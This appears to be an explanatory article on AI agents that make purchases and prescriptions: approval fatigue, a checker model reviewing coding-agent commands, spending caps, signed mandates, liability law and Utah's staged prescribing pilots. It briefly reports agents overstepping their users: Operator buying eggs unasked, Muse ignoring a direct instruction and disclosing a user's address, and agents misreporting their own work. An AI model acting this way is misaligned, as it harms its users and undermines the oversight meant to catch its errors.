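The face or fingerprint check would have stopped Operator from buying eggs without asking. In 2025, OpenAI relied mainly on training its agents to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests, Operator's successor asked before 100% of financial transactions and 91% of the actions that called for confirmation, though OpenAI considered the 91% an underestimate. The Wallet depends less on training, because if a model fails to ask, the card network doesn't issue a token and the model can't pay.

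That protection covers only payments made through the Wallet. If a dot is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, it may not need a token. The user then depends on OpenAI's general rule that purchases need approval.

The token can also cause a new kind of failure. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that shops have spent years training their fraud systems to block automated purchases, so these systems may decline a legitimate one. The hotel could sell out while the traveller believes the room is booked, unless the dot notices the decline and reports it.

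Approving purchases one at a time can also hide conflicts between them. The traveller might approve flights for one week on Monday and a hotel for the following week on Tuesday. Each purchase would look fine because neither approval screen would show both sets of dates.

### Do people read what they approve?

The review step works only if the user pays attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it, can affect how people review even the first request. Approval fatigue builds up over time, as people get so many requests that they stop looking closely at them.

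Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026).

If 97% of requests were fine, someone who read every one would approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, which the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through, it replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

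Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more requests, the rate was about 5%. Fatigue evidently made testers less likely to stop the command, but it can't be the main reason they approved it, because most did so even early on. Automation bias probably explains some of those early approvals. The setting may also have contributed, since testers had less to lose in an environment built for the experiment than people do on their own computers.

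Many Claude Code users have also reduced the number of approval requests they get. 量子位 reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Of these users, 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed programs that can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Matt Robb similarly chose "Allow Always" for his Marketplace messages.

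Users may consider purchases more carefully than commands, because purchases are rarer, have a price, and most people understand a hotel booking better than a line of code. According to Vonk, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they seem to think about requests that concern the agent's overall plan, though some may have changed their minds after seeing it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often Wallet users decline a purchase, which would help show whether they treat purchases more like plans or commands.

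In the earlier example, a check that caught 80% of errors was worth up to $32 on a $2,000 trip, but it would be worth about $5 if it caught only 13.6% of them.

### Can another AI do the checking?

Anthropic also gave the same dangerous commands to an automatic checker. This is a second model that reviews actions in place of the user, and it stopped 89% of them. The published figures are enough to work out how often the checker and the testers agreed:

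| | Checker stopped the command | Checker let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester let it through | 800 | 110 |

The checker was far better than the testers, and combining the two would have improved only slightly on the checker alone. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the checker.

Anthropic makes both the agent and the checker, and it published these results to justify using the checker by default. A checker that blocked everything would stop 100% of dangerous commands, so the 89% figure is useful only alongside the share of harmless commands that Anthropic's checker blocks.

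Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

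OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts, and Muse has its Sentinel. These checks could be very good at catching actions that look dangerous in any context, such as sending a password to a stranger. Booking the wrong weekend doesn't look dangerous, so the checker would need information about which weekend the traveller meant. If it relied on the same ambiguous message as the agent, it could easily make the same mistake.

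### What spending limits can do

OpenAI expects users to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent," according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Instead of approving every purchase, users would set limits on spending, categories or time periods and approve purchases within those limits in advance. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced plans for spending caps, restrictions on which merchants an agent can pay, and rules about when it needs approval. Neither company knew at the time exactly what this would look like for users, as Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported.

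A cap doesn't make mistakes any less likely, but it limits what they cost. Take the earlier agent that pays 100 bills a year, with a one-in-10,000 chance each time of misdirecting $10,000. If the bank refused any payment over $500 without the user's approval, a payment that nobody had looked at could lose at most $500, and the expected loss from such payments would fall from $100 a year to no more than

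$$100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$500 = \$5$$

The user would still have to approve the rent, but twelve requests a year are few enough to read.

The cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. An agent that can spend $50 at a time with no monthly limit could place 40 orders of $49 and spend $1,960 without breaking the rule. OpenAI's earlier checkout system used a more restricted token, which worked only once, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, according to the company's *Delegated Payment Spec*. A thief couldn't use the token after the agent had spent it.

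Merchant restrictions can keep an agent from paying a stranger, but they can't stop it from booking the wrong room at an approved hotel. Neither kind of limit would have helped Robb, because Muse didn't spend any of his money.

Rules about behaviour can cover some cases like his. OpenAI lets users set Custom Rules for their dots. How reliable such a rule is depends on what enforces it. Ordinary software can apply "never pay more than $200" exactly, because it only has to compare two numbers. A model has to interpret "Don't share my address unless the buyer seems serious", and by Robb's account Muse didn't follow even a direct instruction.

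### What a signature proves

Limits and rules are more useful if the shop and the bank can see them too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user asked for and approved. The user's device creates the signature from the mandate's text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

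A signed mandate would have been useful in Robb's dispute with Meta. If it had said "answer buyers, but ask me before accepting an offer", Meta could hardly have argued that Muse had permission to take $10. If it had said "accept any reasonable offer", Robb's complaint would have been much weaker.

The signature can't show that the agent understood the mandate. Suppose the traveller signs an instruction to book "the first week of May", meaning the week that starts on the first Monday, and the agent books from the 1st. The signature is as valid as it would have been for the right dates. The signature also can't show that the agent acted in the traveller's interest. If a hotel's hidden instructions influenced the choice, the mandate would look the same.

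### Wagman's case for better mandates

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that requiring approval for every purchase won't and shouldn't last. She calls an agent that needs approval each time "a faster checkout button". Once users approve an instruction instead of a purchase, she says, the payment system can no longer assume that a person decided to buy a particular item when the payment was made.

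She therefore wants mandates to record not only price, timing and product but also the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user would accept or reject, and when the agent must ask again. Most of the limits OpenAI has in mind for the Wallet are of the kind she considers insufficient.

Wagman is probably too critical of requiring approval at checkout. An agent that spends two hours comparing flights and then asks for five minutes of attention has saved its user most of the work. Her criticism fits small, repeated purchases much better. Few people want to approve every carton of milk, and the Claude Code experiment suggests that people who had to would soon stop checking what they approved.

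Her example is a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

| Mistake | Approving each purchase | $5,000 cap | A more detailed mandate |
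|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend | Catches it if the screen shows the dates and someone reads them | No effect | "Nothing nonrefundable without asking me" forces a question before booking |
| Hotel 40 minutes from the beach | Likely to miss it, since the price and dates look right | No effect | "Within walking distance of the beach" rules it out, if the agent checks a map |
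| No checked bags | Easy to miss, since nothing on the screen looks wrong | No effect | "Two checked bags" lets other software compare the fare with the request |

The cap does nothing because the family never exceeded it. The detailed mandate does best, but the comparison is unfair because it is easy to write the right conditions when you already know what went wrong. A real family might mention the bags but forget to say that one child can't sleep on an overnight flight. A mandate that covered everything would be so long that it would be hard to read.

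In practice, the agent will often write the mandate, working from a conversation. If it has misunderstood the dates, the mandate will contain the wrong ones, and the family will sign it unless they notice the mistake. A mandate therefore still depends on a person reading it, but they read it only once, before the agent has bought anything, and it describes the whole trip. In that way it is more like the plans that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the time than the commands they routinely approved.

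The conditions that require an agent to ask again need to be fairly narrow. An agent that takes 200 actions a week would ask two questions if the conditions applied to 1% of them, but 50 if they applied to a quarter. With 50 questions a week, the user would go back to approving without reading. Some losses would also still occur under Wagman's mandates, and she makes separate proposals about who should pay for them and whose interests an agent must serve.

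### Which decisions does approval protect?

Approval works well for decisions that the user can see on one screen, makes fairly rarely and understands. A hotel booking meets all three conditions if the screen shows, along with the price, the dates of the traveller's booked flights, the cancellation terms and anything the traveller asked for that the hotel lacks. Companies could add these other details without making the agent more capable.

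Medical decisions usually fail the last condition. If a companion tells someone with a tight chest that it is probably a pulled muscle and asks whether they are happy to wait until Monday, agreeing adds no medical knowledge. The person asked because they didn't know whether waiting was safe. Similarly, if an agent reorders a medicine at the wrong dose, a fingerprint check confirms who placed the order but doesn't detect the error. A pharmacist's approval would be much more useful than the patient's.

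Approval also does little to protect users when an agent takes many small actions, such as answering messages or paying for groceries. Spending caps enforced by the bank protect them better, as do choosing actions that are easy to undo and requiring approval only for exceptions.

The tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that the agent's own confidence is a poor way to pick those exceptions. It is safer to base the questions on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a payment to someone new, a nonrefundable fare, or a message containing the user's address.

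## Who bears the loss when the agent is wrong?

Even a well-designed approval screen will let some mistakes through, and the agent can't pay for them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, explains that software isn't a legal person in the United States. It can't own property, owe a debt or be ordered to pay damages. The loss must therefore fall on a person or a company, and if nobody else is liable, it stays with whoever suffered it.

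In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, although another page on the site ruled out claims made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

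The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could also work against the users of personal agents. Muse spoke for Matt Robb when it told a buyer that Robb was at home, just as Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline. A buyer who lost money on a trip made because of such a message might have a claim against the seller, who might in turn have one against Meta.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people and companies that build, alter or use an AI can't defend themselves in court by blaming the AI for what happened, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). In a California case, the seller and the company could still argue that their own conduct didn't cause the harm, or that the injured person was partly at fault.

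### A purchase that was authorised but wrong

Suppose a dot books a nonrefundable $1,940 hotel for the wrong month, and the traveller approves it without noticing the mistake. The traveller could first ask whether the booking is binding.

A contract made by an AI agent is probably binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that can act without a person reviewing each step. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human looks at it. The Act's official commentary, from 1999, treats an electronic agent as a tool and generally holds its user responsible for the results.

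The Act also lets people cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this right by contract, which is one reason companies add confirmation prompts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

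The Forum reads the provision as a possible way to undo an agent's mistaken purchases, but the wording fits such purchases poorly. It covers an error "made by the individual", and here the traveller's own software made the error. Even if a court treated the agent's mistake as the traveller's, the hotel could reply that its checkout page displayed the dates before payment. The provision is more useful to someone who mistypes an order in a shop's chatbot.

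If the hotel keeps the money, the traveller can turn to the bank. The federal rule that applies is Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards and electronic transfers.

| What happened | Credit card | Debit card or transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the account | The user owes at most $50 | The user owes at most $50 after reporting a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft, and more after a delay |
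| The seller didn't deliver as agreed | The user can dispute the charge, usually within 60 days of the statement | Regulation E gives no equivalent right, but the card network's own rules may help |
| The agent bought the wrong thing | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |

The last row follows from how the rules define an unauthorised payment. Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder did not benefit. Under Regulation E, if a customer gives someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's payments do not count as unauthorised, even if they exceed the customer's instructions. This changes only once the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If someone lends a friend a debit card to buy $20 of groceries and the friend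 spends $400, the card's owner bears the loss.

By the same reasoning, a user could have to pay for something an agent bought without asking, such as the eggs Operator bought. But both rules were written with human borrowers and thieves in mind, and how they apply to software isn't settled.

Neither kind of protection therefore covers the wrong hotel booking, because nobody stole the card and the hotel is ready to provide the room that the agent ordered. According to The American Bazaar, Visa's Jack Forestell said that Visa will still ask whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a new problem when both did their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing the data it collects to prevent such errors, but this won't settle who pays for the ones that still occur.

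Some companies offer more protection than the law requires. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Target's terms treat an agent's actions as the customer's own, but the company has confirmed that customers can still return what an agent buys, according to SlashGear. A return policy doesn't help with purchases that can't be refunded, such as a nonrefundable flight.

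### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what their dots do, including any purchases. Users must supervise a dot as closely as the task and its possible consequences require, monitor their accounts, and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

OpenAI's terms refer the traveller to the bank, but the bank regards the purchase as authorised by its customer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods, and that merchants still handle returns and customer service. But the merchant has delivered what the agent ordered, so the traveller could end up back at OpenAI.

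The traveller could recover little from OpenAI. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) provide the service "as is" and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or the user's last 12 months of fees for the service. For a $20-a-month subscriber, the limit is $240, about 12% of the hotel's price. To recover even that, the traveller would have to show that OpenAI was liable.

The terms also require individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and they can always take an individual claim to small claims court. They can't join a class action, which matters because few people would hire a lawyer over a $300 mistake, even if the same fault had cost a million users $300 each. Users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

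Meta advertises Link's purchase protections, but its launch announcement doesn't promise to pay for Muse's mistakes. Meta's terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it acquired, make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

There is a reasonable case for terms like these, since users choose the task and know best what they want, and a $20 subscription can't easily insure a $10,000 transfer. But the company chooses the model, writes its hidden instructions and designs the approval screen, none of which the user can change. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on users. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, prevents companies from contracting out of liability for fraud or deliberate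 injury, but that rule doesn't cover a mistake like misreading a date.

### Harmful health advice

Someone who has a stroke after an AI tells them to wait would usually sue for negligence or under product liability law. To prove negligence, they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

OpenAI states in its terms that its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. But it also invites people to connect their medical records to ChatGPT Health, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee anyone acting on the answers. The standard of care can also rise. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that a court could find today's precautions negligent after the industry has settled on firmer standards.

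Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with a condition recover fully if they go to hospital immediately, but only 35 do if they wait a day. If 100 patients wait because an AI advised it, 65 don't recover, and 25 of those would have recovered with prompt treatment. Each of the 65 can show only a 38% chance (25/65) that the delay prevented their recovery. Courts usually require more than 50%, so all 65 could lose, including the 25 whom the advice harmed. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery, but mainly in malpractice cases against doctors and hospitals.

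Product liability focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. The injured person argues that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate, and in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Hua and colleagues stopped models from giving premature home-care advice by adding a short instruction. A lawyer could use research like this as evidence that the company had a safer, inexpensive alternative.

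The company could reply that advice isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones. A US appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. But it distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. An AI that writes a new answer for each patient resembles the encyclopedia in some ways and the software in others.

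### A failure in a crisis

The best-known ruling on this question came in the Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

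Because the companies settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, which puts pressure on companies to settle, but a family could still lose at trial. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has made similar product liability arguments in a suit against OpenAI.

In the 2025 suit over a teenager's death, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibit under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Families who bring such suits may also have to overcome the courts' traditional view that suicide is an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions where the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. They can respond that the danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI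 estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

If companies were liable only for dangers they had noticed, they would have a reason not to look for them. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to act in advance. As passed in October 2025, it prohibits them from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. As part of the protocol, they must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break.

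People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But the law requires a protocol without setting a success rate for it, so a company whose crisis banner appears unpredictably, as ChatGPT Health's did in tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues, could argue that it has complied. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral.

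### What changes in Europe on 9 December?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by defects even if they weren't careless, and companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

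The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

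| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hotel booked for the wrong month | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Stroke after advice to wait | Yes, if the court finds the software defective and the cause of the injury |
| Death or medically recognised psychological harm after a crisis | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Home address given to a stranger | Not by itself, though it covers an injury that results |
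| Family photos deleted by an agent | Yes, if they weren't used for work |

EU law lets shoppers return most goods bought online within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it gives European travellers little protection against a bad booking.

Product liability law may not cover harm from an AI's wrong health advice. In 2021, the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive also excludes information from its definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad answer is information or a malfunction.

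Which rules apply could also depend on timing. OpenAI opened dots to its $20-a-month subscribers in Europe on 2 December, a week before the new rules begin. The old rules, from 1985, still apply to products already on the market by then. But a software update that substantially changes a product counts as putting a new one on the market, and companies update their agents often.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

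### Should the loss fall on whoever could have prevented it?

Wagman lists five parties who might have to pay when an agent stays within its spending authority but misjudges what its user wanted: the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company. She proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

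Suppose an agent gets the dates wrong in one hotel booking in 200, at an average loss of $1,000 per error. That averages $5 across all bookings. Users could prevent the loss by spending five minutes checking each booking, which costs $2.50 of their time. The provider could instead spend $500,000 on software that compares the hotel's dates with the traveller's flights, or 10 cents per booking over five million bookings. The provider will build the software if it has to pay for the errors. If users have to pay, the provider can save the 10 cents by not building it, and users lose $2.50 per booking if they check or an average of $5 if they don't.

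The answer changes if the traveller types "June" but means "July" and hasn't booked any flights, because only the traveller could easily have prevented that mistake.

Wagman's precedent is the card industry's switch to chips. From October 2015, the US card networks made the shop or the bank, whichever hadn't adopted chip technology, pay for certain counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen by 87% by March 2019. The rule worked as intended, although some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips don't prevent.

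The chip rule was also easy to apply because a shop either had a working chip reader or didn't. It is much harder to settle whether an agent misunderstood "near the beach". A workable rule for agents would need tests almost as simple as the chip rule's, such as whether the approval screen showed the dates and cancellation terms, or whether the agent broke a written condition.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved an obviously dangerous command. If users miss most errors on purchases too, the provider may still be able to prevent them more cheaply than users can, which would be a reason not to make users pay for every mistake that the screen displayed.

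Wagman doubts that the industry will write such rules itself, because every company involved would rather another company bore the loss. Competition might push some companies to offer guarantees, as American Express has, but shoppers can't easily compare guarantees before something goes wrong.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the provider would pay for its agent's errors even if it had taken reasonable care. Injured users wouldn't have to prove negligence, and the provider would have a reason to prevent errors whenever prevention cost less than compensation.

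Prices would rise if companies compensated users for their agents' mistakes. If an agent gets 2% of trips wrong at an average loss of $500, compensation costs $10 per trip, plus the cost of handling claims. Users already bear that $10 on average, but as an occasional $500 loss. Many would prefer to pay $10 on every trip. Careful users might object that they were subsidising people who type vague instructions and approve anything.

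Strict liability could also make users more careless, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. Requiring users to bear the first $50 of each loss, much like the limit on a cardholder's liability for credit card fraud, would give them some reason to check the agent's work. False claims are harder to prevent. A traveller who no longer wants to go to Lisbon could say that the agent misunderstood.

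The objection is more serious for health advice. Suppose an AI's advice prevents ten strokes and causes one. A strictly liable company would pay for the one it caused but earn nothing extra for the ten it prevented. It might then refuse to discuss symptoms, and the people who can't reach a doctor would lose the most. For advice, it makes more sense to ask whether the company took reasonable care and how the AI compares with the help its users could otherwise get. Strict liability suits purchases better, because the losses are easier to measure and the company can limit them with a spending cap.

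Neither kind of liability helps if the company can't pay. Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance, as most states do for drivers. But a faulty update can affect every user at once, which makes agents harder to insure than cars. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an update that costs each of three million users $200. The total loss would be $600 million, but the expected loss is only

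$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$600 \text{ million} = \$600{,}000$$

a year, or 20 cents per user. The insurer would need access to the full $600 million, however. If keeping that money available costs 5% a year, the cost is $30 million, or $10 per user, which is 50 times the expected loss. Spreading the risk across many insurers would lower it.

Insurers are already cautious about covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Requiring providers to buy insurance that few companies sell could drive small providers out of the market and leave users with fewer agents to choose from.

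### Hidden payments from sellers

Liability rules work best when users notice the loss. If an agent picks a hotel that costs $300 more because the hotel pays the agent's provider a commission, the traveller may never complain. Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty, with enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence. She compares it to the rules for brokers and financial advisers.

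OpenAI took no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, while Meta plans to charge businesses for sales that Muse helps complete. Commissions can pay for free agents, so banning them could leave people who can't afford a subscription without an agent. Disclosure is a milder remedy, but a traveller who reads "we may earn a commission" still doesn't know whether a better hotel was available.

An auditor could measure whether commissions change an agent's choices by sending it the same requests many times and randomly varying which hotels pay a commission. Allouah and colleagues used a similar method to study the effect of a product's position on the page. One user's booking can't reveal this kind of bias, so a regulator or an independent tester would have to look for it.

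Courts might also impose a duty of loyalty under existing law. A human agent generally can't take secret commissions at a client's expense. PYMNTS reports that in a discrimination case against the software company Workday, a court accepted that the company could be directly liable on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The case did not involve commissions, but a court that treated a provider as its users' agent could hold it to duties similar to a human agent's.

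Even a loyal agent would need access to online shops. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had given it permission. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that letting platforms block agents in this way could protect their advertising revenue at the expense of consumer choice.

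### Who holds the logs?

Whichever rule applies, an injured user has to show what happened, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

| Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| The conversation | The user and the provider |
| The approval screen as it appeared | The provider, unless the user saved it |
| The pages the agent saw and the actions it took | The provider, with some of it visible to the user |
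| The model version, hidden instructions and internal safety alerts | The provider |
| The order and payment | The merchant, the bank and the user |
| The injury | The patient and the hospital |

A record of the approval may leave out the fact in dispute. Stripe says people who use Link with Muse approve the transaction total in the chat. Proof that a traveller approved $1,940 wouldn't show whether the screen had also displayed the month of travel.

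Muse's audit trail gives users more than many services offer, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that logs can also help the company prove that the user authorised a purchase. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often misreport their own work, so logs are most useful when they record the agent's actions and not only its explanation of them.

A user who doesn't have the records may need to make a legal demand for them. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists a procedure for subpoenas and other civil requests for user data. That is a lot of effort for a dispute over a hotel booking, and small claims courts offer little opportunity to demand documents. Getting records can be difficult even in a case about a death. In a suit filed in December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, accused OpenAI of withholding his full conversations with ChatGPT.

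Stronger privacy could make this harder. In September, Meta announced a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key that only the user holds, so Meta can't read it. This would protect people who tell Muse about their health or finances. But if a user died without sharing the key, neither Meta nor the family could recover the conversations, even with a court order.

Providers could reduce the problem by giving users a complete record of each important decision, including the approval screen and model version, and by preserving their own records as soon as someone complains. Until they do, a screenshot of an expensive booking or a worrying medical answer is worth keeping. Moffatt had a screenshot of his conversation with Air Canada's chatbot, and the tribunal relied on it.

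## How could an agent earn more authority step by step?

People can widen an AI's authority in stages, with each stage depending on the results of the one before. Hospitals do much the same when they train doctors. A senior doctor checks a new doctor's decisions closely at first and less closely later. In January 2026, Utah began trying this staged approach with AI systems that prescribe medicine.

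### An AI that prescribes acne cream

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began using AI to write new acne prescriptions in Utah, for patients who pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that patients answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI can then prescribe only from a short list of approved treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

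For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards. Reports differ on whether this second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers another 500. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter version. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy for which it should hand the patient to a person.

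The pilot needed special permission because Utah normally allows only licensed people to practise medicine. The office and the state's licensing division can suspend a rule like this for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at a time, but they can't suspend federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

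### What would 100 clean prescriptions prove?

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the AI gets fewer than about 3% wrong. After 500, the limit would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that the reviewing physicians notice every error. If they catch only a fraction d of errors, the limit after n clean cases becomes

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n \times d}$$

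If a physician catches only half the errors, the limit after 100 patients therefore rises from 3% to 6%. Two physicians who each catch half, independently of each other, would catch 75% and lower the limit to 4%, which is a good reason to want the state's stricter version.

Even a 6% error rate might be tolerable for acne cream. Most patients given the wrong cream would have irritated skin or acne that didn't clear up, and they could stop using it. Nolla also checks on patients weekly, and they can reach a clinician at any hour. The worst mistake would probably be treating something more serious as acne.

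In emergency triage, a 6% miss rate would cost lives. A hundred clean cases would also prove much less, because most people who ask about symptoms don't have an emergency. Suppose one user in 100 has one, and an AI misses half of all emergencies. Its chance of getting through 100 users without a miss is still

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

Every acne patient, by contrast, tests whether the AI can choose an acne treatment.

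The narrow task makes other safeguards possible. Ordinary software can block a 17-year-old patient, and physicians can review every treatment on the list before any patient uses the AI. Nobody could review everything in advance for a companion that answers any question about any medicine.

A good record on a narrow task is a reason to trust an agent with that task only. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to extend the system to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in using it to treat urinary tract infections and flu. Hundreds of successful acne prescriptions would be almost no evidence that the AI can recognise a urinary infection that has spread to the kidneys.

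Utah has already tightened a rule for this reason. An earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The pilot could originally move to its second stage after 250 patients in total, little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group advances. If all 250 were right, the group's error rate would probably be below 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

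### What the renewal pilot found

To renew a prescription, Doctronic's patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. It can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change the dose. A third pilot, run by Legion Health, renews only psychiatric medicines. The state has set different requirements for each:

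| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs |
| Physician approves first | 100 patients | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | 250 requests |
| Physician reviews afterwards | About 500 patients | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly sample |
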